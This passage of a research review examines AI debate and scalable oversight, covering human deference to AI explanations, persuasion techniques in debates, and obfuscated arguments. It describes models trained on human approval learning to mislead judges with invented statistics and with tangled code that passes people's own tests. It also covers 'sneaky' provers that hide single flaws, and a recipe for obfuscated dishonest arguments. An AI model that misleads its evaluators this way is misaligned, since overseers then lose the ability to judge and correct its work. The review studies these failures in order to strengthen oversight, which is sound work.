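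Later evidence also shows that explanations encourage deference. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an explanation to a correct AI answer raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2%. When the answer was wrong, an explanation lowered their accuracy to 17.2%. It also made them less likely to check the answer by asking a follow-up question, which might have exposed the mistake.

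People who defer to an AI may still doubt their answers. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong AI labels misled people judging whether statements were true, but that people reported less confidence when relying on the AI had led them to a mistake. Accepting only confident verdicts might therefore filter out some of these mistakes, but it would not have helped much with the freelancers, whose confidence in wrong answers grew as they researched.

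All of these experiments used models that are now old, and both research teams report other limits. Si and colleagues tested a small group of online workers with fixed explanations that didn't adapt to the reader. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple kinds of help on two-option questions, and they warn against applying their results to multi-turn debates or expert judges. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they probably also contradict themselves less, which would remove the clue that people in both teams' experiments used to notice GPT-3.5's mistakes.

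### Why an adviser who is wrong half the time hides the problem

People ordinarily defer to an AI because they believe it is usually right. An experiment in which the adviser is wrong half the time removes that belief, and with it any good reason to defer, so it can't measure how much harm the belief causes.

The table below uses Si and colleagues' figures to show how much the adviser's accuracy matters. It covers advisers that are right more often or less often than GPT-3.5, whose single explanations were right 78% of the time, and assumes that people would accept right and wrong explanations at the same rates as in the experiment.

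| How often the AI is right | People with one explanation | People with explanations for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| 60% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 78% | 75.6% | 69.3% |
| 95% | 84.4% | 72.2% |

People seem to supervise an adviser well when it is right half the time, because they are 11 points more accurate than it is, but the same people are about 11 points less accurate than an adviser that is right 95% of the time. Explaining both sides is the better format only when the AI is right less than 60% of the time. People who knew that the adviser was wrong half the time would also trust it less than this calculation assumes, so an experiment with such an adviser would be even less informative about deference.

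Most of the evidence for debate with human judges comes from comparisons with a single adviser assigned the right or wrong answer by coin toss. Carro and colleagues, for example, describe their single adviser as a simulation of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. But a model in ordinary training isn't assigned the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person using AI typically reviews one model's answer, which is closer to consultancy, the single-adviser setup, than to debate.

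Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing new methods with open consultancy, in which the model defends the answer it chooses. At the time, they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which any method had beaten open consultancy.

Debate may still reduce deference, because a judge who hears two copies of a model defend opposite answers doesn't learn which answer the model would have given. This works only if the judge can't guess that answer. Recchia and colleagues use the term "implicit consultancy" for cases in which a judge knows or guesses what the AI would say and leans toward that answer before any arguments begin. They suggest testing for it by showing judges the AI's answer before the debate.

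## How far can persuasive technique pull judges away from the truth?

In the most direct experiment, human verdicts moved about nine percentage points toward the side of an AI debate that used a rhetorical trick. People are easier to mislead when they hear from only one model. After researchers trained small models to win human approval, people accepted at least 50% more wrong answers than before.

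Persuasive technique means anything that makes an argument more convincing without making its conclusion more likely to be true, such as technical-sounding language. It matters for debate because training rewards whatever wins, so models will learn to use more jargon if it impresses judges.

### Rhetorical tricks on one side of a debate

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a short detective story. The judges could not read the story, but the two language models debating it could. One model accused the real culprit, and the other an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original puzzle had blamed.

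In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, and one clue is that pointed heels left marks in the carpet. The debater accusing the innocent Colonel Barrow can reply that his baggy suit has large pockets.

The researchers built the debates in four steps:

1. A language model writes an ordinary debate of six turns. Each side sets out some facts, then argues, then rebuts.
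2. The researchers have the model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques. The other side's turns stay exactly as they were.
3. Six language models judge the original and the new version. The researchers keep the new version only if at least one model switches to the manipulated side and none switches away from it. Otherwise they generate another.
4. A person reads one debate and picks the side that is accusing the real culprit, with a small bonus for being right.

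With four stories, this produced 64 manipulated debates and four originals.

| Technique | What the manipulated side did | Shift toward that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from its opening and measured everything else against it | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as attacking an exaggerated version of the other side's claim | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
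| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | Added a second reason, with facts to support it | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but no single technique had a statistically significant effect, and only about 75 people judged each one. The experiment therefore can't show which techniques work, or whether some work better than others.

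Longer arguments had the largest estimated effect, but they are also the hardest technique to call a trick. They contained an extra relevant reason and extra facts from the story, and a judge who gives some weight to that evidence is not obviously making a mistake.

### What the nine points mean

The 8.6-point figure comes from a model of how often judges choose the debater who speaks first. It assumes that a technique helps equally whichever side uses it:

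shift = ½ × [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

Here σ turns log-odds into a probability, α = 0.448 sets how often the first speaker wins when neither speaker uses a technique, and β = 0.366 is the effect of the technique. Under the model, the first speaker wins 69.3% of the time when using a technique and 52.0% when the opponent uses one. Half of that gap is 8.6 points.

The actual verdicts were less even.

| Who used a technique | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
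|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 72 | 70.8% |
| The first speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| The second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

Compared with the original debates, the second speaker gained 21 points by using a technique and the first speaker lost 4, an average gain of 8.6 points. Perhaps the first speaker had already won most of the judges an argument could persuade. The 72 judges of the original debates may also have favored the first speaker by chance, in which case the two effects are closer than they appear.

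The shift didn't make judges less accurate, because the researchers manipulated the true side as often as the false one. Based on the reported percentages, judges were right about 52% of the time overall and 51% of the time in the original debates. The debates weren't helping judges find the culprit even without the manipulation, although Liu and colleagues describe debate as compromised by cognitive biases. The experiment does show that presentation can decide some verdicts when judges have little idea who is right.

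The researchers discarded every version of a debate that failed to sway a model, so the effect is probably larger than it would be for typical jargon or fallacies. The selection is fairly realistic for predicting what training would do, though, because training also keeps the arguments that win and discards the rest, many thousands of times.

The experiment was also unrealistic because the opponent never responded to the technique. A real opponent could point out that a "localized temporal inconsistency" only means the witness got a time wrong. Liu and colleagues wrote the opponent's turns before adding the manipulation and did not change them afterward. This isolates the effect of the technique but removes the protection that debate is supposed to provide.

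### Does speaking first help?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the original debates, the difference was larger, 75% versus 32%. If speaking order has this much influence, it affects accuracy more than any of the persuasive techniques does.

However, the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. The true side spoke first for two stories and second for the other two.

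| Story | Side that spoke first | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | True | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | True | 66% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | False | 51% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | False | 29% |

These accuracy figures cover the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analyzed. The two stories in which the true side spoke first were also the two easiest for judges. The speaking order may have made these stories easier, or they may have been easier anyway.

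Liu and colleagues argue that balancing order across stories lets them estimate its effect without confounding. But putting two stories in each order doesn't remove the differences between the stories. If order had no effect and the researchers had assigned it at random, the true side would still have spoken first in the two easiest stories one time in six. They calculated their p-value, below 0.001, as if the 369 judges provided independent evidence about order, but there are only four stories to compare.

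There is slight evidence that order mattered. The six language models that judged the original debates got 5 of 12 verdicts right on the first two stories in the table and 8 of 12 on the other two, so the other two weren't harder for the models. But people and models find different things difficult, and 24 verdicts is a very small sample.

Swapping the order within each story would answer the question, and it would be easy here because the first four turns don't respond to each other. A supervisor worried about order could also give half the judges the debate in one order and half in the other. Individual judges might still favor the side they read first, but the order wouldn't give either debater an overall advantage.

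### Noticing the technique

Judges were poor at noticing the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who read a manipulated debate said they noticed biased arguing, compared with 49% of those who read an original one. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the technique.

Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They were asked to identify that side after giving their verdict, so the gap may arise because people who have just rejected a debater's case are readier to call that debater biased, rather than because noticing a trick protects people from it. Judges who identified the manipulated side were also no more accurate about the culprit than the others (52% against 51%).

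Other possible safeguards did no better. Judges who had experience with debates, or who said they were familiar with the technique, followed the manipulated side about as often as others did. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Accepting only confident verdicts, which worked well when judges could rely on verified quotations, would not have helped a supervisor here.

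### Training a model to win approval

Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use. A model might also learn to mislead people without being told to, because people sometimes reward convincing mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

They used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-option questions from QuALITY and argued for its answer. The other wrote Python programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers trained them in three ways:

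- For one version of the question-answering model, the reward came from a model that predicted how people would judge an argument about a QuALITY question.
- For another version, the reward came from a model of which chatbot answers people prefer on Chatbot Arena, a public website.
- For the programming model, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest of the available tests. In a trial run, people had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests of their own, so this imitated their approval.

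People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it and write tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Mistaken verdicts on all answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
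| Questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but people's approval of their answers rose by 6 to 14 points. With the first training method, judges got 58.5% of their verdicts wrong, which is worse than chance.

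The comparison of wrong answers uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so judges' worse performance isn't a result of the trained model failing on harder questions. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, because judges used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most individual judges got worse, including nine of the ten programmers.

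Before approval training, the model's arguments often revealed its mistakes. An argument might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B, and the evidence it invented could be irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics looked authoritative. In the experiments on deference, people caught GPT-3.5's mistakes mainly by noticing contradictions, and here approval training unintentionally removed much of that clue.

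The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. People who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed every test they wrote. In one example, the program the model wrote before training failed the first test a person tried, although it passed 58.3% of the official tests. The program it wrote after training passed all of the person's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

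The programming result is less surprising than the others, because the researchers rewarded the model for passing simple tests and then gave its programs to people who also use simple tests. The rewards for the question-answering model came from real human judgments, so that result is better evidence of what ordinary training might do.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning in general. But a supervisor who needs help judging an AI's work usually can't reward correctness.

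These are large effects for a few minutes of reading, but they may not carry over to debate, because each judge saw one model's answer and nobody pointed out its mistakes. Software that verifies quotations would have exposed some of the invented evidence, but not the genuine but misleading quotations the trained model also used.

### Solutions that are easy or hard to check

Training can also make an AI's work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They trained a large model from the GPT-4 family, called the prover, to write solutions for a much smaller model, called the verifier. Each round had two stages:

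1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The researchers instruct the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky one should write incorrect solutions that it accepts.

The prover's reward depends on how convincing the verifier finds a solution compared with the prover's other attempts at the same problem. Let s be the verifier's score minus the average score of those attempts. Then

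reward = s, if s is above zero and the solution is correct or incorrect as instructed
reward = −s, if s is above zero but the solution is not as instructed
reward = −1, if s is zero or below

Ideally, the prover would always produce correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier would never accept an incorrect one. In practice, the researchers looked for progress toward this ideal.

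They then gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. Contractors became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as those from before training, and many more were correct.

With the sneaky prover, contractors' accuracy started fairly high and fell over the rounds. Early false solutions contained obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single small flaw, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. This result is less certain than the one for helpful solutions because it comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed.

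In a third comparison, the researchers rewarded the prover only for reaching the right answer, with no reward for persuasion. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. People can therefore lose the ability to judge a model's work even if nothing in its training favors deception. This prover also solved more problems than the helpful one, so making solutions checkable lowered the prover's accuracy.

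*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* calls this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a checkable form. The translated solutions appeared easier to follow with no loss of accuracy, but the researchers left testing them with people for later work.

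Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model changed what people could judge. The detective debates are consistent with this finding, since arguments that had swayed at least one model also swayed people. This is useful for anyone who wants to make AI explanations clearer, because models can stand in for some expensive human judgments, but it also means that a model could get better at fooling people by practising on another model.

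### How persuasive current models are

Wen and colleagues used models that were small even for 2024. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of more recent leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with that of human experts. People rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which a person or an AI argued for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

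The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The experts chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could earn bonuses for success. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the experts did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

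Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12.

Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). People were also almost completely unable to detect falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

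These results don't show how often an AI could make a debate judge choose a wrong answer. A policy position has no ground truth, so someone who moves 13 points toward it may have become better or worse informed. Participants gave an opinion and weren't rewarded for getting a question right. A 13-point average shift can also consist of many small changes that would never reverse a verdict.

Most importantly, each person heard only one side. If an opponent had written just as much in the same conversation, some of the effect would presumably have cancelled out. This experiment can't show how large the remaining effect would have been, or in which direction.

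The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. This matters for politics but offers a supervisor little reassurance, because a judge usually decides right after reading the arguments.

The most useful finding for debate is the effect of limiting length and speed. Debate experiments usually give both sides the same limit, which removes one advantage a model could have over an opponent who writes less. But the limit also leaves less room to explain a difficult point.

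### When persuasive skill helps the honest side

Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, because the skill helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent. If this holds in general, judges would become more accurate as AI debaters get stronger.

In the model of the detective debates, the odds that judges would choose a side were 1.44 times as high when only that side used a persuasive technique. The table applies this factor to debates with different levels of judge accuracy without the technique. It assumes that the factor would be the same in other debates, which nobody has tested.

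| Accuracy if neither side uses a technique | If only the false side uses one | If only the true side uses one | If both use equally effective ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 59% | 50% |
| 60% | 51% | 68% | 60% |
| 75% | 68% | 81% | 75% |
| 88% | 84% | 91% | 88% |

Where the evidence is weak and judges are right 60% of the time, one trick can remove nearly all the benefit of a debate. Where judges have verified quotations and are right 88% of the time, the same trick lowers their accuracy by about four points. Good evidence therefore reduces the number of verdicts that rhetoric can change, but some judges are still misled. These manipulations are fairly mild, and a debater that had become much better at misleading people through training would do more damage.

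If both sides use equally effective tricks, judges' accuracy stays the same, so stronger debaters improve accuracy only if their persuasive skill helps the honest side more. It plausibly did in the story debates, because part of the skill was finding good quotations. Sounding like a lawyer is equally easy for either side, so it gives the honest side no similar advantage.

The hopeful argument fails when there is no opponent. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the model judge was less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, and Wen and colleagues' results seem to show the same effect in human judges.

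Debate can also fail when one debater is much more capable than the other. Copies of the same model are well matched, but a supervisor might use an older, more trusted model to criticize a newer one. The newer model would then be able to argue for a wrong answer more skillfully than the older one could argue for the right one.

A dishonest debater may have an advantage over an equally skilled honest one if false claims take fewer words to make than to refute. Suppose a false claim takes 15 words and its refutation takes 45. With 450 words each, the dishonest debater can make 30 false claims, and the honest one can answer only 10. A judge who believes the other 20 will probably choose the wrong side. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people rarely notice inaccurate claims, so this is a realistic worry. The risk would be smaller if judges distrusted the unanswered claims after seeing the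 first few refuted.

An opponent would probably help more with the sneaky mathematics solutions. As those solutions improved, their flaws shrank to a single wrong step. Someone with 45 seconds and no help may miss that step, but an opponent could point to it in a sentence, and the judge could then check it with school arithmetic. This would be a good test of debate because the judge and the debaters would see the same problem.

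A debater who points to the evidence also has to make the judge see why it matters. In the debate about the necklace, one judge had read about the marks in the carpet and the colonel's large pockets. The judge sided with the debater who accused the colonel, and who had used the extra-length technique. The judge explained that the pockets gave the colonel a better opportunity.

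## Which arguments can a judge not settle even when one side is honest?

A judge can't settle a long argument if it contains an error that neither debater can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can only say that some step must be wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they had experts debate physics in front of non-experts. The main reply so far is a mathematical proof about a different form of debate, not an experiment with people.

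### Experts debating physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) describes what the OpenAI team had learned by December 2020. Two debaters who understood physics argued in front of a judge who knew much less. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other did whatever might make a wrong answer win.

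The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read. It preferred physics because the judge would have to follow unfamiliar concepts, which they couldn't do just by reading quotations.

The first judges, hired online, often gave poor verdicts, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team then accepted only people who got full marks on a short reasoning test but answered at least one easy physics question incorrectly.

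The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. It set the target that high because it wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage, which a small average gain over a baseline wouldn't show. However, it published no accuracy figures and held most of the debates among its own members. Its findings are observations about which dishonest tactics worked, without a measure of how often they did.

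In free-form debates, even intelligent and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question were not reliably right. A dishonest debater could dodge a question by pretending not to understand it, then ask a new one to change the subject. A dishonest debater could also set up the problem in a misleading way and make only true statements from then on, so the honest debater had no false statement to point to. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines where free-form debate fails.

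The OpenAI team responded by adding rules. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims, and the opponent objects to some of them. The next round is about one disputed claim, and the debate continues this way until the judge has to decide only one small disagreement. The debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer, so the honest side can object to true claims that create a false impression.

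### Words that change their meaning

These rules made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a short claim taken out of its context can mean several things. A dishonest debater can exploit this even when counting prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the debater says there are five, three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the lower range, or 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the upper one. Either list looks fine by itself, and the judge never sees both, so the judge doesn't see that 5 was counted twice.

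An honest debater can expose that trick in a sentence, but the physics debates had harder cases. Suppose an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub full to the brim, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater claims that the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. Displacement is the space an object takes up under the water, but the debater doesn't specify whether that includes the air.

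| What "the iceberg's displacement" means | Does it increase when the air escapes? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | No, because the air no longer takes up space under the water |
| The ice and the air together | No | Yes |

The argument fails under either meaning, but at a different step. If the opponent says that the displacement doesn't increase, the dishonest debater claims to mean the ice alone. If the opponent says that no water would spill, the dishonest debater claims to mean the ice and the air. The honest side has about 250 characters to explain this to a judge who has only just learned what displacement is. In the team's experience, such explanations didn't work reliably.

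The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater asks for the meaning before the opponent can know which meaning will be convenient. With AI debaters, it would work like this:

1. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever that debater makes a statement.
2. Later, the opponent asks the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent has attacked since.
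3. If the copy says "the ice alone", the honest debater shows that no water has to spill. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater shows that the displacement doesn't increase.
4. If the copy and the debater give different answers, the honest debater quotes both to the judge.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team devised substitutes. A teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement can answer in the debater's place. Or the debaters can go back to where the unclear term first came up and debate again from there, though this depends on both sides acting in good faith.

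In theory, cross-examination also extends the problems that debate between perfect players can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose answers a computer can check in exponential time. The team thought it helped in practice too, but again gave no figures.

### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from pipes. She was fairly sure that the dishonest argument was wrong, because its conclusion seemed to allow perpetual motion, but she couldn't find the faulty step. A non-expert judge is unlikely to find a flaw that an expert who wrote both sides couldn't.

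Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know its conclusion is false but neither knows which steps are faulty. Only a few steps are faulty, and the argument has too many for anyone to check them all.

One simple example uses a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to know which. Whichever claim the honest debater challenges, the opponent can split it into two more in the same way.

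Barnes and Christiano don't think that this particular argument would defeat a judge. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test, so nobody should expect an objector to name the false claim. They worry more about the physics arguments, where they could find no such difference between honest and dishonest reasoning. They also give a recipe for producing obfuscated arguments:

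1. Start with the conclusion you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if your conclusion is false.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your conclusion.
4. Defend both of those statements in the same way, and keep going.

If the conclusion is false, at least one of the two statements in step 3 must be false too. Either the claim isn't true or it doesn't imply the conclusion, and the debater doesn't know which. In the version of this recipe that uses formal logic, each round of splitting doubles the number of statements and leaves exactly one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, and a randomly chosen one has less than a 1% chance of being false.

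As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They were assessing arguments they wrote themselves, and they give no figures for how often judges accepted them.

### Why checking a few steps doesn't help

Consider an argument with 100 independent steps, each of which is 99% likely to be right. The conclusion follows only if all of them are. The chance of that is

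0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The argument therefore has at least one error about 63% of the time. But a judge who checks one step will find an error only 1% of the time. Checking more steps helps slowly, because finding that a step is correct rules out only the 1% chance of an error in that step.

| Steps checked and found right | Chance that the whole argument is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 61% |
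| 90 | 90% |

A debate is supposed to spare the judge from checking every step, because the objector should point out the error. But if the argument has an error that an honest objector can't locate, the objector can only say that one of the steps is wrong, and a dishonest objector can say the same when every step is right.

Suppose a judge thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one bad step. The judge checks a random step and finds it correct. This was certain if the argument was sound and 99% likely if it wasn't, so the judge's confidence that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.3%. After the judge has checked 50 different steps and found them all correct, it is still only 67%.

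The judge is also assumed to be perfect here. A judge who wrongly rejects 2% of the sound steps would find about two imaginary errors in the full argument for every real one. Barnes and Christiano saw a similar difficulty in the honest arguments they wrote about physics. Two of these arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half finished. The honest and dishonest debaters' probabilities for each claim differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

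Changing the burden of proof only changes which side can cheat. If an argument stands until someone finds its error, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument. But if the judge rejects an argument whenever an opponent claims that it has an error somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat any long argument, even a correct one.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the objector doesn't have to find the error. One debater, Alice, is the prover, and the other, Bob, is the estimator:

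1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely each possible answer is to be right.
2. Alice divides her argument into smaller claims.
3. Bob says how likely each claim is to be true, and how likely the claims are to be true together.
4. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for the judge to decide.

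In the last round, Alice receives

reward = d × (v − p)

where p is Bob's probability for the claim, and v is 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. The value of d is 1 if Alice said that Bob's probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, Alice is paid for correctly predicting how Bob's new estimates will conflict with his previous one. She also gets a reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob considers her answer likely.

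Suppose Alice's argument has 100 claims, one of them is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the claim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

On average, Alice gains nothing from the obfuscation, although Bob never found the error. (This is a simplified case. The proof has Bob consider only a few claims at a time, because the amount of computation it allows him grows exponentially with their number.)

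Now suppose that all 100 claims are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same probabilities. Alice honestly says that 99% is too low and gains 0.01 every time. That gain is so small that people would need hundreds of these debates to distinguish it from an average of zero. In this case, the new rules do little better than picking steps at random.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a condition they call stability. If each part of an argument has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

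chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means that the conclusion doesn't depend on every detail. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority disappears is at most 4%. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100, so the argument could be certain to fail even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

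The proof guarantees Alice a minimum average reward if she has a stable argument for the right answer and knows whether each of its claims is true. It also shows that if she lies, Bob has a strategy that can keep her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable, and that needs only modestly more computation than hers. The rules therefore reject some true arguments to stop false ones from winning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software instead for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step.

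The result also holds only on average, not in every debate. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but constructing it by the proof's method requires the right answers, so training would have to find the strategy in some other way. Three additional researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. The error came from the definition of stability.

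### What people have not yet tested

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the new rules in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the rules solved her original examples and noted that they excluded arguments in which every step has to be right. She was commenting on the earlier definition of stability, but the 100-step chain still does badly under the corrected one.

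She also suggested a more hopeful explanation for the physics debates, that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence than with one long chain of argument. This would be worth testing even without the new rules, since it only requires giving the debaters different instructions.

In another reply, Irving adds that the guarantee holds only if Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. This matters for supervising advanced AI, because if Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to work through an argument that Bob can't assess.

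Neither publication reports a debate under these rules with a human judge. The judge only has to decide a simple claim at the end, but that claim may be one of the barely disputed ones that judges in the physics debates would have needed 99% confidence to get right. If judges share a bias, Alice could also steer the debate toward claims they tend to misjudge.

The later experiments with human judges provide little evidence about how common obfuscated arguments are. Irving thinks the experiments since the original proposal have been too weak to detect the problem. One quotation could often settle a debate about a story. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their technology questions were hard because the content was unfamiliar, not because they required many steps of reasoning. Michael and colleagues add that their debates may allow strong dishonest strategies that their debaters didn't discover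 or gave up on too soon. A debater trained over millions of games would be more persistent.

### Recognizing such an argument, and declining to judge it

A judge may be able to tell when a debate is unlikely to produce a reliable verdict. One sign is that the debaters disagree completely about the conclusion but almost agree on the probability of each step. Another is that the conclusion depends on every step being correct. The judge can test for this by picking a few steps and asking, for each one, whether the conclusion would still hold without it.

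The objector may also have a good separate reason to reject the conclusion, as Barnes did with perpetual motion, without being able to say where the argument goes wrong. The judge might then do better to compare a short reason for the conclusion with a short reason against it than to keep searching the long argument. Barnes and Christiano were wary of relying on this, because non-experts are bad at weighing two whole arguments against each other.

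They also considered whether a judge could recognize an obfuscated argument because it doesn't resemble how anyone comes to believe something. Honest arguments can also differ this way, because experts often reach a conclusion through intuition or a shortcut, then have to build a longer argument that a layperson can follow. Length and dependence on every step are no more reliable as signs of dishonesty, since true arguments can have both features. A judge can use these signs as a reason to abstain, but not to decide which side to believe.

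A more direct test would measure whether the objector can find errors in this kind of argument. A supervisor could take several similar arguments that are known to be sound, secretly put an error in one step of each, and give them to the objector. If the objector usually finds the altered step, its failure to find an error in the disputed argument is good evidence that the argument is sound, but otherwise the failure means little. The test could still give false reassurance, because a planted error may be easier to spot than one the other debater designed so that nobody would find it.

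A judge who abstains from some debates makes fewer mistakes but also gives up some correct verdicts. Suppose a judge hears 100 debates, of which 70 depend on short arguments and 30 on long ones that nobody can settle. If the judge is right 88% of the time on the short ones and no better than chance on the rest, judging all 100 gives about 77 right verdicts and 23 wrong ones. Abstaining from the 30 leaves about 62 right and 8 wrong. Abstaining is worthwhile if wrong verdicts do serious harm and someone else can deal with the remaining cases.

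Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions depend on arguments too long or fragile to verify. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write a case that a layperson could check. A judge who abstains whenever this happens will lose much of the knowledge that made the expert worth consulting, and may have nobody else to ask.

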